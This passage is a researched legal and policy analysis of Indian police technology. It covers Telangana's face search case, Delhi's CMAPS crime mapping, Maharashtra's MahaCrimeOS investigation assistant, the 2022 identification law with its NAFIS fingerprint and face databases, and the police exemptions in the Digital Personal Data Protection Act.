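The police have also kept changing the system. Anand is now the state's police chief, and in October 2026 he launched the new face search apps with their 980,000 photographs. In 2023 police sources put the database for Hyderabad alone at nearly 40,000 people. The two figures cover different areas, but the affidavit before the court describes an older system than the one in use. If the judges ruled on that older system now, the police could say that the ruling concerned software they had replaced. Delay also strengthens the argument, which convinced the majority in the Aadhaar case, that shutting down a working system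 would itself cause harm.

The petition did make a police commissioner state on oath whom his officers search and what records they keep, which years of RTI requests had not done. Masood can now compare Sajjanar's vehicles with that statement, but he needs a hearing first. Daily Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Rahim's petition about Delhi together with earlier ones on the issue, so the Telangana judges may have a reason to wait.

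The High Court could limit the harm from delay without deciding the constitutional question. It could order the police to preserve every search log and to search a person's face only after an officer has recorded grounds for suspecting them, unless the person is missing or dead. Anand told the court that his officers searched only suspects' faces and that the system logged every search, so it would be awkward for the police to object.

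## Crime-prediction and investigation software in Delhi and Maharashtra

S.Q. Masood knew when the police photographed him, so he had an incident to complain about, but people affected by other police software often don't. Delhi's crime-mapping system helps decide which streets officers patrol, and an AI assistant in Maharashtra helps police write letters, read bank records and plan investigations. Someone may meet a patrol or find their bank account frozen without any reason to suspect that software played a part.

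### From an emergency call to a patrol

In 2015, Delhi Police and a research institute of India's space agency began developing the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS), a web application for every police station in the city. CMAPS uses calls to the emergency number 100, CCTNS records and older crime data, according to *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*, a review by the digital rights group SFLC.in.

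When someone dials 100, a call-taker notes the details and assigns the call to a category of crime. The incident then goes on a digital map, and the software marks hotspots, the places where incidents cluster. A common way to do this is to divide the map into small cells and count the recent incidents in each. Commanders can then send more patrols to the cells with the highest counts. At its simplest, this method predicts that crime will continue where it has recently occurred. It is not clear whether CMAPS uses a more elaborate method, and police forces have often refused RTI requests about the design and accuracy of such systems.

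The sociologist Shivangi Narayan did fieldwork with Delhi Police in 2017. In 2020 she and Vidushi Marda, a lawyer, published *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System*, which found historical, representational and measurement bias in the data. Narayan described the fieldwork in The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*. Call-takers told her that people in "posh areas" do not dial 100 and that people in poor areas are always fighting and asking the police to intervene. Some thought that women who reported sexual harassment mainly wanted to teach men a lesson. A call-taker who believes this may file a serious complaint under a minor heading.

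The call-takers also worked with a poor address database, which was worst for temporary settlements. If they pinned every call from an unmapped settlement to the same landmark, scattered incidents could look like a hotspot. Narayan's account shows how such errors could arise but does not count the misfiled or misplaced calls, so how far they distorted the maps is unknown.

An officer who blamed "Muslim areas" for crime showed Narayan maps from the previous few days, on which those areas looked free of crime. He said the residents went elsewhere to steal. Narayan concluded that officers treated such results as aberrations but took even a small rise in the same areas as confirmation. The map contradicted the officer's prejudice, and following it would have spared the residents some police attention, which complicates the usual criticism of predictive policing. Better data would not have helped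 much if officers believed only the maps they agreed with.

Despite these doubts, Parliament's standing committee on home affairs urged other states to follow Delhi's crime analytics model, according to IAS Gyan's *Police Model*. Next IAS, a coaching site for civil service candidates, reports that Delhi Police have since planned AI software to forecast crime hotspots, direct patrols and identify habitual offenders. It is unclear whether this software would replace or extend CMAPS, or how many stations still use CMAPS. The police do not appear to have published any evaluation of whether CMAPS reduced crime. *Infrastructure shortcuts*, a scholarly chapter on predictive policing, notes that some British and American forces have stopped using it.

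### When patrols create the data

Critics fear a feedback loop in which officers record more offences where they patrol more, and the software then sends them back to the same places. SFLC.in describes this risk for Indian communities that the police already watch closely. Marda told Analytics India Magazine that evidence was mounting that predictive policing reinforces social inequality.

The strength of the feedback loop depends on where the data come from and how the police use them. Suppose areas A and B have the same amount of crime, and residents of each phone in 50 offences a month. Six of the ten patrols start in A and four in B because A was policed more heavily in the past. Each patrol records two more offences a month that nobody phoned in, and from the second month the police reassign patrols based on the previous month's records.

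| How the police reassign patrols | Patrols in A, month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to all records | 6 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| In proportion to offences that patrols found | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All to the area with more records | 6 | 10 | 10 |

If the data include calls and police allocate patrols proportionally, the old skew almost disappears by the third month, but without the calls it never changes. Sending every patrol to the top hotspot makes a small initial difference permanent.

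CMAPS draws heavily on calls, so its feedback loop is probably weaker than that of a system built on arrests. A more serious problem is that residents of some areas may call more readily than others. If residents of area A phoned in 60 offences and residents of area B only 30, with the same amount of crime in both, A would keep getting two thirds of the patrols however long the system ran. Whether that harms A depends on what the patrols do. Residents who called for help may welcome them, and B may lose out on protection. If officers mostly stop and question young men, the patrols harm A.

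First information reports are more open to police influence than calls, because an officer decides whether to register one. SFLC.in writes that these reports undercount crimes against women, caste violence and offences by powerful people. In the eastern state of Odisha, government auditors found thousands of first information reports and minor cases missing from CCTNS, according to Outlook India's *CAG Flags Lapses In Odisha's CCTNS*. The problem also exists outside India. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used 207,447 crime records from Baltimore, cautions that crimes unknown to the police probably affect how predictive policing algorithms behave.

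### Maharashtra's assistant for investigators

Maharashtra set up a state-owned company called MARVEL in March 2024 to build AI tools for its police. *'MARVEL' Brings AI-Powered Crime Prediction to Maharashtra's Law Enforcement*, published by the Union government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, describes predictive models that highlight trends for officers to interpret. The company's best-known product, MahaCrimeOS, instead helps officers investigate reported crimes, mainly online fraud.

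CyberEye, a software company, built the engine, and the assistant uses OpenAI's large language models through Microsoft's cloud service. These models learn from huge amounts of text to produce likely sequences of words. *A race against time* (Lim, 2025), an article published by Microsoft, describes officers using the assistant in Nagpur district. The last column of the table below gives examples of possible errors, not reported ones.

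| Stage of a case | What the software does | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Extracts details from documents, recordings and handwritten notes in English, Hindi or Marathi | A wrong digit in an account number |
| Plan | Suggests steps based on police protocols and criminal law | An offence that does not fit the facts |
| Requests | Drafts letters to banks and phone companies | A demand for an uninvolved person's records |
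| Replies | Analyses call and bank records and summarises them | An innocent explanation left out |
| Suspects | Searches public sources and links cases | Two people with the same name treated as one |

Microsoft's *Safeguarding Society with Visionary AI Leadership* adds that the tool "profiles persons of interest". It doesn't explain what goes into a profile or how long the police keep one.

There appears to be no published count of the police stations using MahaCrimeOS in 2026. In December 2025 it was running in 23 stations in Nagpur, though Microsoft's other account counts 25 pilot stations, including the cybercrime station. Microsoft's *Maharashtra leads India's AI-powered cybercrime fight* (2025) said that the chief minister had "proposed" extending it to all 1,100 stations in the state, so that figure is a target. Race IAS's *Integrating AI in Police Operations*, another exam-coaching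 page, dates the start of the statewide rollout to January 2026.

Maharashtra has not settled on a single tool either. In July 2026, police in Beed district completed a state evaluation of their own system, DeepEye AI, which drafts first information reports and charge sheets. In November, the chief minister announced that the state was developing another system, Tapas Sarathi, to cover cases from the first report to the charge sheet, according to IANS's *Maha CM Fadnavis inaugurates high-tech facilities for Brihanmumbai Police Commissionerate* (2026).

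### Workload and speed

The police have good reason to want help with cybercrime. People in India reported nearly 2.27 million cases in 2024 and lost more than 228 billion rupees. In the fraud case that Lim described, the victim had sent more than 3 million rupees to a fake share-trading app. The money had passed through 40 to 50 banks, and an officer had to write to each one. Such delays give thieves time to move the money again. The police had recovered about 800,000 rupees from frozen accounts.

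Ashish Singh Thakur, the officer in that case, said gathering the information took about a week instead of two to three months. He now handles seven or eight cases a month, up from one. Particle.news' *Maharashtra to Roll Out MahaCrimeOS AI Across 1,100 Police Stations* reports that officials claim investigations take up to 80% less time.

These figures are not enough to establish a typical gain. Thakur's example is a reduction of about 90%, more than the officials' maximum. SuperKalam's *How AI tool developed with Microsoft is helping Maharashtra police solve crime* reports that the police used the system in 261 cases between April and December 2025. That is about 11 per pilot station. At seven or eight cases a month, Thakur alone would have handled between a fifth and a quarter of the 261 cases. A proper evaluation would compare similar cases handled with and without the software, and measure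 how much money victims recovered and how often the police pursued the wrong person.

Still, the software very likely saves some time. Software is good at drafting 50 near-identical letters, and Thakur said he no longer has to worry about making mistakes in them and having to start again. The same benefit appeals to police in other states. Pillai (2026), in *Smart Policing*, reported that police in the northern state of Haryana had set up an AI task force to trace suspicious transactions.

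### Invented and missing facts

A language model can write a fluent sentence that its source does not support, because it produces likely text without checking it against the evidence. It can also omit important details. In police work both errors can persist, since later documents often copy earlier ones. Errors in the first information report matter especially because defence lawyers compare it with the complainant's testimony at trial. If the software adds a detail she never gave, she may appear to be lying when she contradicts it, and if it leaves out a threat, she may appear to have made the threat up later.

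Small error rates also add up across many letters. If each of 50 letters had an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Officers make mistakes in their own letters too, so the software's error rate is best compared with theirs. Neither Microsoft nor the police appear to have published an error rate for MahaCrimeOS.

Microsoft states that human oversight remains central. At each pilot station, one sub-inspector and one head constable learned to operate the software, according to The Hitavada's *AI joins the Force For smarter probe, Maha Police deploy 'Crime-OS'*. Harssh Poddar, who runs MARVEL, told Lim that some investigators "almost froze" when they faced a cybercrime case but now worked with more confidence. Those officers have the most to gain from the tool but are also the least likely to notice a bad suggestion.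 An officer who compares every extracted number with the original complaint will also save less time than one who signs without checking.

The evaluation of DeepEye is the most detailed published test of a tool of this kind in Maharashtra. *DeepEye AI* (Gajbhiye, 2026) reports, from a police press release, that three outside experts reviewed 65 test cases in one day. The police said the software could draft a first information report in three to four minutes instead of the usual three to four hours. The experts were satisfied, but *DeepEye AI* gives no error rate. Even if they had found no serious error in 65 representative cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.5%, or one draft in 22. The Beed police trained the system on every first information report in the district since 2017, so it may have learned their habits in choosing charges.

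Poddar also headed the Nagpur Rural police, the force that piloted MahaCrimeOS. That experience probably helped MARVEL build a tool officers would use, but it makes him a poor judge of whether the pilot succeeded. Deshpande and Anam, lawyers at the Internet Freedom Foundation, objected to another Maharashtra AI tool because it had no independent evaluation. They asked two questions that also apply to MahaCrimeOS: how a person the tool wrongly identified would get redress, and whether documents and witnesses that contradicted its result would be considered.

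### Privacy review without a visible search

The proportionality test is easier to apply to MahaCrimeOS than to CMAPS. MahaCrimeOS handles bank transactions, phone records and profiles of named people, which clearly raises privacy questions. A CMAPS hotspot map may not name anyone, so a resident who asked a court to apply Puttaswamy to CMAPS would first have to show that a count of crimes on their street invaded their own privacy. That would be difficult unless the police had used the system's suspect analysis on them.

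For MahaCrimeOS, the state can cite the criminal procedure code of 2023, which lets the officer in charge of a police station demand documents that the officer considers "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. This power predates the software, and a letter demanding bank records does not become unlawful because software drafted it. But the provision relies on an officer's judgment about each request. If the software picks the accounts and the officer signs 50 letters without reading them, it is doubtful that anyone has considered whether the records are necessary. The provision also contains nothing about building profiles from the replies.

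At the necessity stage, a court could ask whether ordinary forms would be enough. CyberEye's founder told Lim that police reports used different terms for the same fraud and that officers had no standard notice for banks. A fixed template that copies the account number from a checked field would solve much of these problems without a language model. The case for a model is much stronger for reading handwritten complaints in Marathi or summarising thousands of transactions, because templates cannot do those tasks.

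### Equality and reasons

For crime maps, the right to equality in Article 14 is a better basis for a challenge than privacy. Article 14 concerns how the state treats one group compared with another, so a petitioner need not prove that the police examined anyone's data. The petitioner also need not prove that the police intended to discriminate. In *Lt. Col. Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), a case about women army officers, the Supreme Court accepted that a neutral rule can discriminate through its effects. The Court asked whether the rule affected one group disproportionately and whether it reinforced that group's disadvantage.

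A challenge to CMAPS could rely on police records instead of the error rates on which Masood's equality argument depends. A court could order Delhi Police to produce the number of calls, patrols and stops for each area, and compare areas with similar numbers of calls. If people in Muslim or Dalit neighbourhoods (Dalits are the castes once treated as untouchable) were stopped twice as often per call, the police would have to explain why, even if nobody had inspected the algorithm.

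The police could reasonably argue that sending patrols where people ask for help is rational, and that a map may be fairer than an officer's hunch. Narayan's interviews are good evidence of prejudice among officers, but they do not show that CMAPS made patrols less equal than before. A petitioner would need the figures to show that, and the interviews give a court grounds to order the police to disclose them.

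The duty to give reasons is more useful against MahaCrimeOS than equality is, because the harm usually falls on one person at a time. Article 22 of the Constitution requires the police to tell arrested people the grounds for their arrest, and a software suggestion would not be an adequate ground. An officer should be able to name the transaction or message that led to the suspect. People who come to police attention but are not arrested have no similar protection. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Citizenship at the Altar of Algorithms*, a critique of AI in immigration enforcement, contrasts the European Union's right to an explanation with the lack of a comparable Indian statute. The police also do not have to publish an impact assessment before they deploy such a tool, as Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) observed.

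Legal Service India's *Maharashtra Introduces MARVEL* described the company's data governance policies as still in development. Those policies could at least require officers to keep the complainant's original words, the software's draft and the signed version of every first information report. A defence lawyer could then compare the three to find any invented sentence.

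## The 2022 identification law and the national police databases

The *Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022*, which the Parliament of India passed that April, governs one large group of the records that police software searches. It lets police and prison officers take "measurements" of convicts, arrested people and some others, and lets the National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB) keep these records for 75 years. The Act replaced the Identification of Prisoners Act of 1920. Hyderabad's police commissioner cited both statutes to defend face searches.

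### Whose measurements the police may take

The term "measurements" includes fingerprints, palm prints and footprints, photographs, iris and retina scans, biological samples and their analysis, and "behavioural attributes" such as signatures and handwriting. Section 3 requires these people to provide them on demand:

- anyone convicted of any offence;
- anyone arrested in connection with any offence, or held under a preventive detention law, which allows detention without trial to stop a feared future act;
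- anyone whom a magistrate has ordered to give security for good behaviour, a kind of bond to keep the peace.

Under the 2022 law, a head constable can make the demand without asking a magistrate. The 1920 Act required a magistrate's order for photographs, according to the statement of objects that the home minister signed for the 2022 bill.

The offence can be trivial, but people under arrest may refuse to give biological samples unless the alleged offence was against a woman or child or carries at least seven years in prison. Two students who challenged the Act in 2026 overlooked this right to refuse when they argued that someone arrested for speeding would have to give such samples, an example that ThePrint's *Delhi HC seeks Centre's stand on plea against criminal law* (2026) quoted. They were right that someone convicted of criminal defamation could have to give a DNA swab, because convicts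 don't have the right to refuse.

Section 5 is broader because it lets a magistrate order "any person" to give measurements if the magistrate finds it "expedient" for an investigation or legal proceeding. The person does not have to be a suspect, and expedience is a much lower standard than necessity. Anyone who resists a lawful demand commits an offence, and officers may still take the measurements.

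The Government of India's *Criminal Procedure (Identification) Rules, 2022* narrowed these powers in ways that matter to protesters. Police may not take measurements from people whose only alleged offence is breaking a prohibitory order, such as a ban on gatherings, or from people they arrested only as a precaution. Rediff (2022) reported that Amit Shah, the home minister, promised Parliament that the police would not collect biometric data from political detainees. The rules partly carry out that promise, but the Act contains no such exception.

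The protection is fragile because the limits are in the rules, not the Act. PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi group that analyses legislation, points out in its *Rules and Regulations Review* that rules cannot alter their parent Act, and that these limits may do so. The government could also withdraw the limits by notification, without a new Act.

### Deletion after an acquittal

Commentators disagree about whether the police must delete the records of people who are acquitted. The Internet Freedom Foundation argued in a court petition that the Act and Rules do not automatically require deletion, according to The Leaflet's *SC refuses to examine constitutionality of Criminal Procedure Identification Act*. PRS reads the Act as requiring the records to be destroyed, but the Rules as leaving the individual to request this.

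The text supports PRS. Under Section 4(2), "all records of measurements so taken shall" be destroyed, unless a court or magistrate gives written reasons for keeping them. The duty applies when three conditions hold:

- the person has no earlier conviction for an offence punishable with imprisonment;
- the case ended in release without trial, discharge or acquittal;
- all legal remedies have run out.

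An acquitted person has nothing left to appeal, so in practice the last condition means waiting for the prosecution's appeals to end. Some defendants in the Delhi riot cases waited more than six years just for the first verdict.

The foundation is nevertheless right about how deletion is likely to work. The only route in the Rules starts with a request to a government-appointed "nodal officer", who checks that the record is not linked to any other criminal case and then recommends that the NCRB destroy it. Neither the request nor the check appears in the Act. An acquitted person could therefore ask a High Court to enforce the Act directly, but would first have to find out that the NCRB still had the record.

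The deletion rule also has gaps. A witness who gives fingerprints on a magistrate's order is never discharged, acquitted or, in any ordinary sense, "released without trial". On a literal reading of the Act, the NCRB could keep that witness's prints for 75 years but would have to destroy those of someone acquitted of robbery.

The rule covers only measurements taken under the Act, so it does not apply to photographs the police obtained in other ways, such as those of "rabble-rousers" that Delhi Police compiled from protest footage. The NCRB may also share records with any law enforcement agency. The phrase "all records" seems wide enough to include the copies those agencies hold, but the Rules make nobody responsible for tracing them.

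### Taking, searching and scanning

The Act does not mention facial recognition. How much of it the Act authorises depends on what the police are doing.

| Police action | Authority in the 2022 Act and Rules |
|---|---|
| Photographing an arrested person | Clear, under Section 3 |
| Searching a watchlist of such photographs | Partial: the NCRB may process and match records |
| Scanning people who were never arrested | None |

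The government can cite Section 4 as authority for searches, because it lets the NCRB process measurements together with criminal records. Under the Rules, an authorised officer sends a request through a registered device, and the NCRB does the matching. A court could reasonably accept that comparing photographs is a form of matching, even though Parliament did not name the software. The argument is strongest for an arrested man who gives a false name, because the police can lawfully photograph him and compare the picture with earlier ones.

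The Act's authority for matching is weaker when the image is a still from a street camera, since no officer took a measurement from the person in the picture under the Act. The Act also gives the matching power to the NCRB, so it probably does not cover Delhi's own software or Telangana's app. Even for the NCRB, neither the Act nor the Rules set a match threshold, limit searches to serious crimes or require an officer to record a reason for searching. A court that reads legality as requiring a fair procedure could find the authority inadequate because of these omissions alone.

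Live scanning is different because the software has to process every face to find those on the watchlist. Jain reported that in August 2026 Delhi Police told the Supreme Court that their software at student protests captured only people with criminal records. That may be true of the alerts or the stored data, but it cannot be true of the scanning.

In his petition over those protests, Rahim argues that the Act gives the police no power to capture the faces of people at a peaceful assembly. His list of the people the Act covers omits Section 5, under which a magistrate may order "any person" to give measurements. That section does little to help the police, because it requires a magistrate to consider a particular investigation or proceeding and make an order. A police decision to look for wanted people in a crowd involves no such investigation, proceeding or order.

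### NAFIS and Abhigyan

The National Automated Fingerprint Identification System (NAFIS) is a national database of fingerprints from criminal cases. The NCRB runs it from the Central Fingerprint Bureau in New Delhi and combines prints from all the states, according to IAS Gyan's *National Automated Fingerprint Identification System*. Police forces can upload prints and search the database in real time.

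Each person in NAFIS receives a National Fingerprint Number for life. Vajiram and Ravi's *National Automated Fingerprint Identification System*, a guide for civil service candidates, explains that the number starts with a two-digit state code and that the system logs the person's later cases under it. This lets an officer in one state find an arrest in another even if the person has changed names. Police across the country can also still find an old arrest if nobody deletes it after an acquittal.

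Officers can run these searches on the street with Abhigyan, an NCRB mobile app that captures a person's fingerprints and checks them against NAFIS. According to The News Minute, Rahim's petition alleges that police used the app on people at the 2026 protest without arresting them.

If so, the fingerprint checks are easier to challenge than the cameras. Scanning someone's finger clearly takes a measurement from them, while the police can argue that filming a public place does not. The Act lists fingerprints and lets officers demand them only after an arrest or on one of its other grounds. The police might reply that people agreed to the check, but refusing a lawful demand is a crime, so a protester facing an officer with a scanner could hardly be sure they were free to refuse.

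### The planned national face database

In 2019 the NCRB invited bids for a national Automated Facial Recognition System. The bureau would host a web application that every police station could search, according to Biometric Update's *India issues RFP for national biometric facial recognition system*. An officer in the field would photograph someone and send the picture to the local station, which would look for a match.

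The Internet Freedom Foundation sent the NCRB a legal notice asking what law allowed this, and the bureau cited a 2009 Cabinet note, a paper that a ministry puts before ministers when it wants a decision. The note concerned CCTNS, the police records network, and predated the tender by ten years. It could show that ministers had approved spending on a records system, but it gave the police no power over the public. It is even weaker authority for limiting privacy than the executive order under which Aadhaar began, because that order at least dealt with Aadhaar itself.

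The home ministry told the upper house of Parliament in 2020 that it had approved the project. It gave assurances that the system would use only police records and that only police officers would have access, according to Biometric Update's *India authorizes roll out of automated biometric facial recognition in police investigations*. The tender did not match the first assurance, because its sources included passport photographs, and most passport applicants have never been arrested. Biometric Update's *National biometric facial recognition system tender delayed for eighth time* listed these photographs alongside CCTNS and other criminal justice records.

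By then the NCRB was revising the 172-page tender. The revised documents of June 2020 ruled out another controversial feature of the original plan, which was to connect the system to a large network of CCTV cameras for live recognition. This left a tool for searching individual pictures, although a police force could still take those pictures from its own cameras. Biometric Update's *Bids for India's national biometric facial recognition system pushed back* reported that the bureau then postponed the deadline for a tenth time, from 6 to 27 August, for "administrative reasons".

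It is unclear whether the NCRB awarded the contract, or whether any national system was running as of December 2026. The 2022 Act would give such a system a better legal basis than the Cabinet note did, at least for photographs that police took of convicts and arrested people. The Act would not cover passport photographs, which people gave to a different authority for a different purpose.

In the meantime, state forces have built part of what the tender described, as Telangana did with its TSCOP app.

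### Challenges to the Act

Harshit Goel, a lawyer, challenged the Act in the Delhi High Court on 19 April 2022, before the police had begun to use it. He warned in his petition that the law could help create an "ideal" citizen who obeys and does not dissent, according to MediaNama (2022). Two days later the judges said the case "requires consideration" and gave the Union government six weeks to reply, LiveLaw reported. That September the Madras High Court, in Tamil Nadu, asked the government to respond to a similar petition.

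The Internet Freedom Foundation went to the Supreme Court instead. In early 2024, two judges declined to examine the Act because they wanted a High Court's opinion first, and the foundation withdrew its petition. By then, Goel's case had been before the Delhi High Court for almost two years.

The two students who filed the 2026 challenge, Sahibe Alam and Saurabh Tripathi, attend Jamia, a university in Delhi. They allege that police took their photographs and fingerprints in April 2025 after a peaceful campus protest, according to Particle.news' *Delhi High Court Seeks Centre's Response to Plea Challenging Biometric Data Law*. The police registered a case against Tripathi for offences including defacing public property, but none against Alam. The students want the court to strike down the Act and order their data destroyed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Delhi HC notice to Centre on plea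 challenging new criminal data law* (2026).

Alam may be able to win without showing that the Act is invalid. Section 3 requires an arrest in connection with an offence, a preventive detention or one of the other listed grounds, so if none applied, the police exceeded the power Parliament gave them. Tripathi's case is a better test of whether Parliament could give them that power for minor offences.

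Rahim's petition describes the Goel and Alam cases as pending in the Supreme Court, but press reports place both in the Delhi High Court. *Delhi High Court Seeks Centre, NCRB Response On Plea Against Law* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that the court issued notice in Alam's case on 25 February 2026 and listed it for 19 March. There appear to be no reports of a transfer, or of a ruling on the Act's validity by December 2026.

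The government first raised a procedural objection in Goel's case. Its lawyer told the court, according to NDTV, that nobody could challenge a law "in vacuum", meaning without a petitioner whom the law had harmed. That objection will not work against Alam and Tripathi, who say the police took their fingerprints.

The law has been defended on its merits mainly in Parliament. In the bill's statement of objects, the government argued that modern techniques give reliable results, that police need to take measurements from more kinds of people to gather admissible evidence, and that this would raise the conviction rate. Shah added that the law would exclude brain mapping and lie detector tests. The students accept that preventing and investigating crime is a legitimate aim, so the dispute is about how much data the police need for it.

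### Whether the scope and retention are necessary

At the necessity stage, a court could consider the less intrusive alternative of limiting compulsory photographs and fingerprints to people accused of serious offences. Parliament already included such a limit in the Act for biological samples, so it would be hard to argue that one is unworkable.

The government could reply that a man arrested for petty theft may be wanted for murder in another state. This is a good reason to compare his fingerprints with those from unsolved cases when he is arrested, but a much weaker reason to keep them afterwards. The police could run the search once and delete the prints if it found nothing and no court convicted him. They would lose only the chance of linking him to a later crime.

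How much that loss matters depends on the wording of the test. If an alternative must be "equally effective", almost any limit on a database fails, because a larger database will nearly always identify someone a smaller one would miss. The same reasoning would justify taking every adult's fingerprints. For the necessity stage to place any real limit on these databases, a court would have to use the Bilchitz approach, which accepts an alternative that substantially achieves the aim, and ask how many crimes the extra records have solved. The government's statement of objects contains no such figure.

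The 75-year retention period is harder to defend than the scope. It is the same for a murderer and for someone convicted of a minor public order offence. A 20-year-old's record would last until the age of 95, and most people over 30 would die before theirs expired. The Act also applies the same period to fingerprints and photographs. Fingerprints change little in adulthood, so old ones can still identify a person, but faces age, which makes a photograph from 40 years ago far less useful.

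Long retention also makes face searches less reliable. If the police added 100,000 new people every year, the database would eventually hold 7.5 million faces with records kept for 75 years, or 1.5 million with records kept for 15. At the same match threshold, a search of the larger database would produce up to five times as many false matches. If retention periods were shorter for minor offences and restarted after a new conviction, the police would keep the records of active offenders while removing many that could only produce false matches.

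The requirement to request deletion should fail even under the "equally effective" wording. Parliament has decided that the police do not need the records of most people who are finally acquitted, so automatic deletion would not deprive investigators of anything they are entitled to keep. PRS notes that the juvenile justice law makes the authorities responsible for deletion, with a board directing the police to destroy a child's records. The NCRB could do something similar for adults, since it writes the procedure for destroying records and already groups each person's cases under one fingerprint number.

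## The Digital Personal Data Protection Act and its exemptions for the police

The deletion duty in the 2022 identification law covers only the records that officers take under that law. The DPDP Act, by contrast, will apply to almost every organisation that handles digital personal data, including police forces. However, most of the Act does not take effect until May 2027, and it will then exempt police face searches from nearly every duty except keeping the data secure.

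### What the Act creates and when it starts

The Act defines a "data fiduciary" as whoever decides why and how to process personal data, a "data processor" as whoever handles data on someone else's behalf, and a "data principal" as the person the data describe. The Act counts the state as a person, so Delhi Police will be the data fiduciary for their face database, just as a bank is for its customers' records.

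A data fiduciary needs consent, or another ground listed in the Act, to process personal data. It must keep the data accurate if it will use them to make a decision about the person. It must protect the data from leaks, report any leak, and erase the data once they have served their purpose. People can ask for a summary of their data, request corrections or erasure, and complain. A new regulator, the Data Protection Board of India, will investigate breaches and impose fines.

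The Union government is bringing the Act into force in three stages, set out in the commencement note to India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023).

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the Board's establishment and appointments, rule-making powers, a bar on civil suits, and a change to the Right to Information Act |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
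| 13 May 2027 | The duties, the rights, the exemptions, and the Board's main powers to inquire and fine |

Consent managers are companies that let people give and withdraw consent to many organisations in one place. They could apply for registration from mid-November 2026, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). They matter little to policing, because the police seldom rely on consent.

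The Act's duties have not started as of December 2026, so nobody can use it to make a police force correct, delete or secure personal data. The police also do not need their exemptions yet.

### A face search under the Act

Suppose that in June 2027 Delhi Police run a CCTV still from a theft through facial recognition software, and it returns an old photograph of a man who was in another city on the day of the theft.

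The Act covers digital data about an identifiable person, which plainly includes a named photograph on a watchlist. It is less clear whether the Act covers face templates made from passers-by who match nobody on the list. The police could argue that a template without a name identifies no one, but the definition requires only that the person be identifiable, and the police make the templates to identify people. The Act has no special category for biometric data, so a face template gets the same protection as other personal data, such as a delivery address.

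Section 3 excludes data that people have made public themselves, and gives the example of a blogger posting on social media. If a force built a watchlist from public profile pictures, it could claim that no part of the Act, including the security duty, applied to those pictures. The claim would be much weaker for footage of someone walking down a street, because that person has published nothing and the camera created the data.

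Next comes the ground for processing. Section 7 lists "certain legitimate uses" that do not require consent, and three of them could suit the police:

- performing a function of the state under any law;
- complying with a court order, such as one to look for missing children;
- keeping people safe during a disaster or a breakdown of public order.

The first is wide enough for most police work because it does not require the data to be necessary for the function. Section 4 defines a lawful purpose as any purpose that the law does not expressly forbid. The requirement of legality is stricter because a law must authorise what the police do, so a face search could satisfy Section 4 and still fail the proportionality test.

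In the theft case, the police would need neither consent nor a legitimate use to process the data. Section 17(1)(c), in the text on India Code, exempts data processing from most of the Act when it is "in the interest of prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution" of an offence or any other breach of the law. The exemption also removes all the rights of the people whose data is processed and any restriction on sending the data abroad. It covers even trivial breaches, such as ignoring the mask rule that Hyderabad police were enforcing when they photographed S.Q. Masood.

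Several other exemptions in the same list, such as the one for enforcing a legal claim, apply only where the processing is "necessary". Parliament left that word out of the exemption for crime. A court could still read in a necessity requirement, but the plain text requires only that an officer be looking for offenders.

The exemption leaves the police with two duties. They must have reasonable security safeguards, and they are responsible for complying with the Act, including when a supplier processes data for them. The second duty adds little if hardly any of the Act's other obligations apply. PRS Legislative Research's *Legislative Brief Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2023* similarly described the exemption as covering every obligation except data security.

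A search for a missing adult, where nobody suspects a crime, would probably fall outside the crime exemption. The police would then have to keep the data accurate and report leaks, but Section 17(4) frees state bodies from the duty to erase data, whatever they use it for. The Act regulates the search for missing people, one of the least controversial uses of facial recognition, more strictly than the search for suspects. A police force that keeps one database for both could claim the crime exemption for all of it.

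### What a wrongly matched person could demand

The man in the theft example could demand very little from the police.

| What he might want | Provision | Can he demand it from the police? |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the data held on him | Section 11 | No |
| Correction or erasure | Section 12 | No |
| Accurate data behind decisions about him | Section 8(3) | No |
| An answer to his complaint | Section 13 | No |
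| Notice if his data leak | Section 8(6) | No |
| Secure storage | Section 8(5) | Yes |
| Compensation | None | No |

Even if a court struck down the crime exemption, the man could not use the rights to a summary, correction and erasure. Those rights cover only data that a person gave by consent or volunteered, and he never agreed to be on a watchlist.

He would gain more from the duty of accuracy. Section 8(3) requires a data fiduciary to ensure that personal data are complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use them to make a decision affecting the person or to pass them to another organisation. Without the exemption, he could argue that a watchlist entry that omits his acquittal is incomplete, or that a case file naming him as the thief is inaccurate.

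A person would learn little by asking the companies that gave the police their data. If a mall handed over its footage after a written request from an authorised agency investigating an offence, Section 11(2) lets the mall omit this from its answer.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) will also require the mall to keep the personal data it processes, along with the logs, for at least a year, so that the state can use them for security or for any function under a law. The Union government can demand information for those purposes through authorised officers, and can forbid the company to tell the people concerned if disclosure might harm India's sovereignty, integrity or security. The mall may therefore have to keep a face scan that a shopper wants deleted the next day. This gives investigators more data to draw on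 than if companies deleted what they no longer needed.

### Exempting a whole agency

Section 17(2)(a) goes further than the crime exemption. It lets the Union government exempt any state body it names from the whole Act, including the duty to keep personal data secure, on grounds that include the security of the state and public order. The Act also does not apply when the Union government processes data that an exempt body gives it.

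The wording leaves it unclear how much of an exempt body's data processing is exempt. On one reading, the government needs one of the listed reasons to choose the body, and everything the body then does is exempt, including payroll. On the other, each act of processing must serve one of those reasons. PRS Legislative Research's summary follows the narrower reading, which seems more sensible. Even on that reading, the exemption would cover cameras at a protest, because police almost always describe crowd surveillance as a matter of public order.

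Under the Constitution, Maharashtra is responsible for its own police, but only the Union government can exempt them from the Act. It would have to publish the exemption in the official gazette but would not have to lay it before Parliament. Rules and notifications restricting transfers of data abroad must be laid before Parliament.

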